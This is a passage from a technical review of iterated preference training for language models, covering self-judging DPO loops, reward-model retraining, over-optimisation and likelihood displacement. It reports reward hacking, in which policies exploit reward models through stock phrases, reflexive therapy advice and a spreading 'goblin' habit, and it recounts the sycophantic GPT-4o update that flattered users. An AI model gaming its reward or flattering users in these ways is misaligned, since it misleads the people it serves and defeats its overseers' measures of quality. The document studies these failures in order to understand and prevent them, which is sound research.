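With an implicit reward, this change in the judge is built in. The score of an answer records how much training has raised its probability, so a wrong label in one round becomes a reason to prefer similar answers in the next. Chen, Liu and colleagues compute the score from the last two models. If $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model before the last round and $\pi_t$ the model after it, the reward is $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$. If winners were drawn at random with the probabilities this reward implies, an exact round of DPO starting from $\pi_t$ would give

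$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\, e^{r/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t\,\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}.$$

This is a full-strength version of the momentum step that He and colleagues deliberately add to DPO, so each round would repeat the previous round's change even if the first set of labels was wrong. The real loop can move even faster because it treats the best of 16 answers as certain to be preferred to the worst.

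*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even simpler judge, which scores an answer by the logarithm of its probability under the current model. With the current model as the reference, the exact update is $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. At a beta of 1, an answer that starts at 60 per cent probability, against 40 for its only rival, rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent over three rounds. This loop can improve a model whose most likely answer is usually the best one, but it also makes the model more certain of its most likely answer when that answer is wrong.

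DICE, a method from Chen, Liu and colleagues, limits its own errors with a length penalty and the original preference pairs, which made up half the training data in the best setting. Without the penalty, the chosen answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers tuned the penalty to bring this difference as close to zero as possible, and reached −21 characters.

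In the first round, the length penalty mattered far more than including the original pairs. Zephyr-7B, a model already trained with DPO, reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.3 per cent when trained on only new pairs without the penalty, and 18.9 with it. Adding the original pairs raised that only to 19.0. Doubling the penalty cut answers to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4, so too large a penalty is also harmful.

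Over two rounds, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7 to 19.0 and then 20.7 per cent. That of a Llama-3-8B model rose from 18.2 to 25.1 and then 27.6 per cent. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the researchers saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. Fresh answers clearly helped, even with an imperfect judge, since training Zephyr for a second round on the original pairs alone left it with a win rate of only 5.0 per cent.

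The implicit reward ranked the model's own answers fairly well. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of a sample of pairs, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. This advantage may be limited to answers close to the model's own, since separate reward models generally do better across a wide range of tasks when they have plenty of data. The sample also came from the first round, before repeated training had had much chance to make the implicit reward less accurate.

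### Discounting inconsistent labels

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran a self-judging loop on Llama-3 for five rounds of preference training, more than the other studies. They ranked five answers to each prompt by implicit reward, then used DPO to train on the highest- and lowest-ranked. Quality here means average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics, a score that long-winded answers can't easily inflate.

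Accuracy in the plain loop rose from 80.2 to 81.0 per cent in the first round, then fell to 80.7, 79.3, 75.6 and 68.6. The decline accelerated, as one would expect if a judge made worse by one round labelled the data for the next. Llama-2, a weaker model, never improved and lost nine points in two rounds.

Wang and colleagues blame overconfident labels. When two answers are equally good, the judge must still pick one, and DPO treats that choice as certain. They found that successive models in the plain loop ranked the same five answers very differently. The correlation between the rankings was −0.22 and then −0.08, where 1 means the same order and −1 a complete reversal.

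CREAM uses this inconsistency to soften the labels. The current model and its predecessor both rank the answers, and the average correlation $\tau$ gives a consistency rate $C = (1+\tau)/2$. The loss is then

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) \;+\; (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w),$$

so the model trains on every pair in both orders, with different weights. Setting the derivative to zero shows where training on a pair stops:

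$$s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) = \log\frac{C}{1-C}.$$

At a consistency of 0.75, the implicit rewards of the two answers end up 1.1 apart, and at 0.5 the model learns no preference from the pair. Ordinary DPO has no such limit on the reward gap when each pair appears in only one order.

With this loss, Llama-3 rose to 83.7 per cent after the third round and fell only to 82.7 after the fifth. CREAM thus delayed the peak by two rounds and made the decline much gentler. With an outside reward model helped by the tests' correct answers, Llama-3 reached 83.1 per cent in one round but fell to 82.1 in the next, so even better judgements did not guarantee continued gains.

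CREAM measures whether two related judges agree, but both can make the same mistake. A model that reliably overrates long answers will look consistent from one round to the next. CREAM therefore protects against errors that vary between rounds, but not against a constant bias, which adds up faster. Training two internal judges to agree has the same weakness, and Zhou and colleagues note that their judges favour longer answers.

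### When the pairs stop teaching

A loop can also stall without getting worse. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied this in SPIN, a self-play method that takes the chosen answers from an existing dataset and only the rejected ones from the model. After the first round, successive models' answers had almost identical log-probability distributions. In theory, the model should stop changing once its answers match the dataset's, but here it stopped while its answers were still far from the dataset's.

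Yang, Le and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that some labels are bad, because SPIN always labels the model's answers as rejected, even though GPT-4o-mini rated about 30 per cent of them as at least as good as the dataset's. In one example, the dataset's answer to a request for a clothing review was a refusal, while the model wrote the review. The second reason is that the model already separates the two kinds of answer by a wide margin, which supposedly leaves the loss too small to drive learning.

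The second explanation doesn't fit the loss as written. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of a round, so every pair has half its maximum effect on the weights, however different its answers are. The model may still separate the answers in each pair very quickly, after which the pairs have little further effect. That would produce the same stagnation.

Their method addresses both problems. A stronger model scores the two answers to decide which is the chosen one, and a small trained component adds random noise to the reference model's probabilities for the rejected answer. The noise makes the pair look less well separated, so the pair keeps affecting the weights for longer. With Zephyr-7B, the method's win rate against the baseline, as judged by GPT-4, exceeded its loss rate by 29.4 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from the stronger scorer, which brings outside judgement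 into every round.

Pairs in which the model writes both answers can stop being useful for a different reason. If all the candidates for a prompt are about equally good, there is no clearly better answer to select, which is the zero-spread problem again. Shen and colleagues found high similarity within a model's own pairs, which suggests that this can start early.

The process is easier to see on problems with checkable answers, because the answers can be judged by a simple rule. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 write out its reasoning on problems with known solutions. They preferred reasoning that reached the correct answer over reasoning that didn't, and included a term in the loss to keep the probability of the chosen answers from falling. AIPO later used a similar term. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6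 per cent to 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 per cent over four rounds.

The gains shrank from 17.5 points to half a point, but accuracy did not fall. A problem yields a pair only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong, so problems drop out as the model learns to solve them reliably, and those it never solves contribute nothing. The rule can still reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number, but it doesn't favour any length or style, and its standard stays the same as the model changes.

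### Does the moving reference cause the late decline?

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, attribute the late decline to the reference model. In ordinary iterated DPO, each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, so bad labels in one round also distort the reference against which the next policy is measured. They argue that these errors accumulate and cause performance to oscillate.

Their method builds the reference from the whole history instead. If $\theta^{(0)}, \ldots, \theta^{(T)}$ are the weights of all the models so far, the next reference has the weights

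$$\theta^* = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t = 1.$$

The shares $\alpha_t$ are learned from preference pairs while the old models stay frozen. They are trained to make the merged model favour chosen answers over rejected ones as strongly as possible, with a bonus for spreading the shares out. Without the bonus, almost all the weight tended to go to one model.

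Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds. They labelled the new answers with a reward model, then swapped a fixed proportion of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained model's answers with those from the model before any DPO. The table gives win rates after each round.

| Labels swapped | Latest model as reference (%) | Merged model as reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
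| 10 per cent | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30 per cent | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50 per cent | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70 per cent | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

Merging clearly helped in this experiment, but the evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. With no swapped labels, ordinary iterated DPO improved in every round even though its reference moved each time, so a moving reference alone was not enough to cause a decline within three rounds. One rise followed by one fall is also too little to show oscillation.

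The usual DPO result also explains the noisiest rows. If one answer in each pair is truly better and a proportion $p$ of the labels is wrong, the exact DPO solution gives the better answer an implicit reward that is higher by $\log((1-p)/p)$. This gap is 2.2 when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, 0.85 at 30 per cent and zero at 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information. At 70 per cent the gap is negative, so DPO trains the model to write worse answers, and they get a little worse each round.

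In the rows with 10 and 30 per cent noise, most labels are correct, yet the third round made the model worse. An accumulating error could explain this, but so could overfitting to the wrong labels, which could happen even with a fixed reference model. At 10 per cent noise, rDPO, which corrects the loss for the expected share of wrong labels, reached 65.9 per cent, compared with 59.7 for ordinary DPO and 68.4 for the merged method. Much of the damage may therefore come from the wrong labels.

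The gains from merging also don't rise steadily with the proportion of swapped labels. By the third round, the merged reference was ahead by 6.9 points with no swapped labels, 8.7 with 10 per cent and 5.7 with 30 per cent. Even the unswapped labels included some of the reward model's own mistakes, but a 6.9-point lead without added errors suggests that preventing label errors from accumulating isn't the main benefit, and merging probably helps in some other way too. Learning the shares gives the method an extra pass over preference data, and averaging the weights of related models often improves them anyway. A plain average with equal shares did less well, at 63.7 per cent with 10 per cent of labels swapped, though it still avoided the third-round fall.

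A merged reference resists drift to some extent because part of it comes from the first model, so the penalty covers some of the movement from earlier rounds. But a reference closer to the first model should slow good changes as well as bad ones, and the merged method was already ahead after its second round. Fu and Xue did not include a run that used the first model as the reference throughout. Such a run would still have had noisy labels but a fixed reference, so a fall in its third round would have been strong evidence against their diagnosis.

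## What happens when a reward model is retrained every round?

Retraining the reward model on fresh preferences every round makes it harder to exploit, but it doesn't repair a policy that has already learned to exploit it. In the fullest test so far, by Wolf and colleagues, true quality improved for about three rounds and then levelled off when each round restarted the policy from the first model. It stayed poor when each round continued from a policy that had gone wrong. Retraining also doesn't correct biases in the preferences themselves, so if the people who supply them like flattery, a more accurate reward model will reproduce that preference more closely.

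### Why a fixed reward model goes wrong

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. Training then pushes the policy towards answers that score higher than almost any of those, and the reward model has little data on such answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that the first model's answers mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model has seen few good answers when it has to tell good ones from excellent ones.

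*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. The paper attributes the eventual fall in true quality mainly to errors of this kind. Random noise in the scores does less damage. If noise and true quality are both normally distributed with equal variance, each one-point gain in score brings an average gain of half a point in true quality, so quality never falls as the score rises.

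Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked how these errors grew during training. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised policies against only one of them. Both reward models gave similar scores until a policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the policy's answers higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because the two halves came from the same source and the reward models may share mistakes.

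### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic responded with what they call iterated online RLHF. Roughly once a week, they had crowdworkers choose between pairs of answers from their best policies. Earlier training had pushed these policies towards high scores, so their answers fell where the existing reward model had the least data. The team added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the whole collection, and restarted policy training against it.

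The researchers worried that reinforcement learning would make the answers too similar to compare usefully. They partly addressed this by deploying several versions at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

The iterated loop produced better models, but it also added data, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test on a 52-billion-parameter model. They trained one policy against a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. They trained the other against a reward model that had learned from the same number of comparisons, split equally among answers from early models, answers that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and answers from the iterated loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the newer and better answers had improved the reward model without more labels.

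However, answers become harder to judge as the policy improves. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74 per cent of comparisons between answers from early models, 70 per cent between selected answers and 67 per cent between answers from the loop. Good answers differ less from one another, so each round's labels are harder to learn from. The reward model's scores still did not match how much the crowdworkers thought the policies had improved.

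Retraining a reward model on new labels doesn't fix a problem caused by how the labels are collected. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers in the harmlessness comparisons, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a sensitive question looks like. Recommending professional help was an easy way to score well, and more comparisons of the same kind would have changed little. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

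### What repetition should gain

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a prediction for this kind of loop, based on its single-round curve, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$. Suppose that the policy covers the same total distance $d$ from the first model in $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final quality is

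$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The gain from $k$ rounds over a single round is $b\,d\log k$. In units of $bd$, the gain is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The gain comes from smaller errors on unfamiliar answers, and $b$ mostly represents those errors. Random noise lowers $a$, and more rounds don't change that.

The prediction also depends on each round stopping before it goes far past its own peak.

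### Four rounds with a model standing in for people

Wolf and colleagues tested such loops with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human judges. Each round had three steps.

1. The latest policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
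2. A new reward model, always starting from the same base model, trains on the preference data.
3. PPO trains the policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps.

Every 300 steps, the reward model and the gold model both score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. The researchers treat the gold score as the true quality. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for most set-ups and four for one. The table shows the three choices they varied.

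| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, an equal sample from every round, or everything | Keeping everything was best |
| Reward | Latest reward model, the mean or lowest score from all of them, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | First model, latest model or a blend | First was most robust, latest did not recover, the blend partly recovered |

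The KL penalty in these runs was tiny. With beta at 0.0001, a KL divergence of 200 from the starting policy lowers the reward by only 0.02 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference that small corresponds to a judge who prefers one answer 50.5 per cent of the time. The choice of reference model therefore can hardly have mattered, so any difference between restarting and continuing must come mainly from the weights at the start of the round. The experiments on restarting under DPO could not separate the effect of the reference model from that of the starting weights.

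### A better reward model, with fading gains

When the loop kept all the preference data and restarted the policy, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. The policy also reached higher quality at a given distance from the first model. In most set-ups, the gains faded after the third round. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every set-up.

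Average scores don't show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, using a statistic that is zero when the distributions match. In every round, the mismatch shrank at first and then grew as the policy moved far from its starting point, with the fastest growth in the first round. Each new reward model was reliable near the answers it was trained on and less reliable further away from them.

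In the first round, gold scores dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at high divergences however the researchers combined the data. Keeping all the data gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

Keeping the comparisons from every round had a built-in advantage, because the reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, while the others still had 1,000. That difference could matter a great deal at this scale, since reward models in the experiments behind the scaling laws learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. An equal sample from every round, with the total held at 1,000, did only slightly better than the latest 1,000 alone, so the number of labels probably explains more of the advantage than including earlier rounds. Fresh comparisons also mattered, since the loop that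 used only the latest 1,000 ended up far ahead of its own first round. Bai and colleagues' test with equal numbers of comparisons also suggests that freshness matters.

Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than keeping the old data. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or lowest score worked considerably better and came close to keeping all the data.

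### Why continuing from the latest policy failed

Loops that continued from the latest policy did worst. They over-optimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A loop that combined its preference data the same way but restarted the policy improved every round.

The scaling-law prediction assumes that the policy keeps moving away from the first model, as it did in these failed runs. But it also assumes that each round stops before it does harm, whereas PPO here always ran for 6,000 steps. Continuing might work much better if developers stopped each round when true quality peaked, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for this reason. Developers would need a reliable measure of true quality to know when to stop.

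Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy. PPO learns only from answers that the policy actually writes. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, that the policy writes the better one with probability $p$, and that its reward is higher by $\Delta$. If $z$ is the log-odds of the better answer, the average reward changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{dz} = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

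The push towards the better answer is $0.25\Delta$ when $p$ is 50 per cent. If over-optimisation has reduced $p$ to 1 per cent, the push is about 25 times weaker, and at 0.1 per cent it is about 250 times weaker. Even if the new reward model ranks the two answers correctly, the policy writes the better one so rarely that PPO has almost nothing to reinforce. The new preference pairs also get worse, because both answers in a pair are likely to be versions of the same bad one.

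In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem. Late in training, when a policy's answers had become more alike, their reward model often gave all the answers to a prompt nearly the same score. This supports the entropy explanation, but Wolf and colleagues' results don't test it directly because they cover reward and KL divergence, not entropy. Restarting avoids the problem because it restores the first model's weights and, with them, the variety of its answers.

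The blend is a compromise. Each round starts from the weights

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

where $\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}$ are the weights at the start of the previous round, $\theta_{k-1}$ are those at its end, and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the second round starts halfway between the first model and the first round's result, and the third round's starting weights are still a quarter the first model's. Average quality improved steadily over the rounds but didn't catch up with restarting, and the most badly over-optimised seeds never recovered. The blend did much better with the larger reward model, perhaps because the policy then suffered less damage in the first place.

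Restarting limits how much the loop can gain, because each policy has to relearn everything in one round. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the blend could match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they ran only four.

### Larger models and targeted retraining

Wolf and colleagues used a policy of 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They justify this with a result from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by about the same amount against the same reward model. That comparison covered only two sizes and a single round, so it is weak evidence about repeated rounds in a large model.

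In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The counsellor's score on an outside benchmark of counselling conversations peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 towards the end of training, while the reward kept rising. A second policy, trained on story writing, showed the same pattern.

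The researchers then tried to repair the counselling reward model, using a list of 20 habits that the policy had exploited, such as asking several questions at once. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's own answers. In each pair, the chosen answer showed none of these habits and the rejected one showed at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. A policy trained against it still improved at first and then got worse, mostly through different habits.

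This experiment retrained the reward model once, and no psychologist judged the new pairs. The chosen answers also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so they may have carried over its other mistakes. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. The result shows that other exploits are still possible after the known ones are removed, but it doesn't contradict the finding that fresh, independent labels help.

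Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a large language model reviewed a sample of answers, identified any suspicious pattern that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote a penalty for it. A smaller model then checked every new answer for these patterns. The counselling score peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.84 towards the end. Because both language models also judge the answers, their preferences affect the reward too.

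Fresh labels are the expensive part of iterated RLHF, and Huang and colleagues consider that fully retraining the reward model each round also takes too much computing power. They instead update only a small part of it at every training step, using the policy's internal activity as an extra input. The method needs no new labels because it treats the answers that the reward model currently scores highest and lowest as chosen and rejected. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.9 to 6.1 per cent over the same training without it. But a reward model that learns from its own scores can reinforce its own mistakes, as can a policy that judges its own answers.

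### Errors that retraining can't remove

Wolf and colleagues measured quality but did not track any trait. The counselling experiment suggests that a single quality score can miss large changes in a model's replies. The benchmark score fell by less than a tenth from its peak, while the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. By the end of the story-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

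The gold model also can't reveal a bias in the judge, because it supplies the labels and then measures the result. To see why this matters for traits, write the reward model's score in round $t$ as

$$r_t = q + c + e_t,$$

where $q$ is the true quality of an answer, $c$ is the judge's lasting bias for or against it, and $e_t$ is the reward model's own error. Fresh labels can shrink $e_t$ but not $c$. As in repeated DPO, exact training adds up the rewards when each round uses the latest policy as its reference, so after $T$ rounds the bias counts $T$ times. A trait that the judge likes therefore keeps growing even if the reward model copies the judge perfectly. If the reference is always the first model, the bias counts only once. No published experiment has tested this prediction with a retrained reward model.

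### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward strengthening a trait in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

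A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

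A small change in the balance between two rewards can make a trait more common instead of less common. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer one point less than a plain one, and user ratings give it one point more. Flattery loses 0.2 points overall if the main reward has a weight of 0.6 and user ratings 0.4, but gains 0.1 if the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If 10 per cent of answers are flattering at the start and beta is 0.1, one exact round reduces that share to 1.5 per cent with the first weights and raises it to 23 per cent with the second.

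OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. But those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had entered the training reward, so any behaviour that feedback had encouraged was likely to score well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

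The GPT-4o sycophancy case shows that a changed reward can strengthen a trait in a large deployed model within a single update, but it provides little evidence about repeated rounds. GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, but OpenAI gives no sycophancy scores for any of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trait had been building up. OpenAI's general description of post-training starts from a pre-trained base model and does not indicate that flattery in one version's weights carried over to the next. OpenAI also published no tests that removed one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update used reinforcement learning and had no DPO version for comparison.

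### A habit that grew across several models

A later OpenAI case spans several models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose again with GPT-5.4. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

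The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. But during training the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion as in answers with them, even though the reward applied only to the latter.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the word more common in the model's answers, those answers enter the supervised fine-tuning data, and the next round of training reinforces the habit. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

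Reused answers could explain that increase, but so could the reward itself, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company has since both removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, so even if the goblins disappeared completely, that would not show whether the reward or the reused answers had sustained them.

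## Which features of DPO could make it less stable than a separate reward model?

DPO could be less stable than methods with a separate reward model because its implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording, training can make the chosen answers less probable, and the loss barely constrains answers outside the data. Within a round, no judge scores the new kinds of answer that the policy begins to write. Most of the evidence for these weaknesses comes from a single round of training. Reward-model methods can also fail, because reinforcement learning can push the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, and this failure has appeared over several rounds.

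### An implicit reward tied to wording

If the implicit reward misjudges unfamiliar answers, the policy gives those answers the wrong probabilities too. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with separate (explicit) reward models trained on the same preferences, using three language models of two to seven billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments, which is nearly a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90 per cent, by about three percentage points on average and seven at most. The gap also appeared when the prompts stayed the same and only the writer of the answers changed, as happens in every round of a loop.

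They also ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, once with the explicit reward model as the judge and once with the implicit reward. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1 per cent to 13.6 and then 13.9 with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.0 and then 11.1 with the implicit reward's. Neither loop got worse, and both had almost stopped improving by the second round. Both loops used DPO for the updates, so the result favours the explicit model as a judge but doesn't show whether PPO is more stable than DPO.

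Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap between DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model to how each computes its score. An explicit reward model scores an answer using the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training it to favour one wording can leave the score of another wording of the same answer unchanged, or even lower it.

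In the simplified case where every answer is a single token and the internal representations stay fixed, DPO changes only the weights of the chosen and rejected tokens. Any two tokens outside the training data then get the same implicit reward, whatever they mean, so DPO ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their representations resemble those of the training answers.

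In a test with real models, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, almost reversing the intended preference.

The researchers then trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on ordinary preference data. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

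| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

DPO's implicit reward did worse than a separate reward model on new wordings, but not on new subjects. After training on chat, it scored ten points higher than the separate model on maths and code.

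An older explanation for the gap was that a DPO model must learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that involves finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward model did. The same language model could not write any correct routes, so recognising good answers does not require the ability to produce them.

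Whether poor ranking makes a policy unstable is less clear. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no visible relationship, among models of the same size, between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the policy's answers. Dependence on wording might even slow a trait's spread, since a preference for "Friday is a lucky day" may not carry over to "the omens favour you". But in the OLMo 3 experiments by Blank and colleagues, DPO passed on a habit of giving in to objections through pairs with no clear examples of it, so its effects are not limited to the wording of its pairs.

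### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose a model has three answers to the interview question. It recommends rehearsing 30 per cent of the time, gives the same advice with a lucky omen 20 per cent of the time, and calls preparation pointless 50 per cent of the time. The judge prefers the first answer to the second. After training, the probabilities are 15, 2 and 83 per cent. The loss has fallen because the chosen answer is now 7.5 times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.5 times, but the model gives the good answer half as often and usually calls preparation pointless.

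*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answers' probability. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Displacement would not happen if DPO could adjust each answer's score separately. In a neural network, answers share weights, so pushing down the rejected answer also pushes down others that resemble it. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the condition for this. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change of weights would raise each one fastest. A small DPO step on the pair changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

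$$\text{chosen:}\quad \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad\qquad \text{rejected:}\quad g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their dot product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is 1.6, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change by −0.6 and −2.4. Both answers become less likely, while the difference between their log-probabilities grows by 1.8. A small enough step never shrinks this difference, because its change is proportional to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$.

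Jian and colleagues also state that the gap between the raw probabilities always grows, but this is wrong when the gradients point in similar directions. If the chosen answer starts at 50 per cent and the rejected one at 10 per cent, the same step changes their probabilities in proportion to −0.30 and −0.24, so the gap shrinks.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the lost probability can go to the answer that was already most likely. This is because pushing one answer down raises the scores of all the others, which the model converts into probabilities, in proportion to their current probabilities. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely. For example, suppose three answers have probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 per cent, and training pushes down only the last. One large gradient step of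 size 2 on the scores changes the probabilities to 84.5, 15.4 and 0.04 per cent, so the second answer loses almost half its probability without being rejected.

In DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer cancels this effect at the first token where the two answers differ. Later tokens follow different text in each answer, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly.

In a small experiment, Jian and colleagues found that DPO shifted probability towards the most likely answer. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. They left out the model's most likely answer, which they did not want to encourage. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. On the maths test GSM8K, DPO cut the same model's accuracy from 44.3 to 35.4 per cent,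 while a version that combined DPO with continued imitation of good answers reached 49.3 per cent. Ordinary DPO lowered the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by less than one percentage point.

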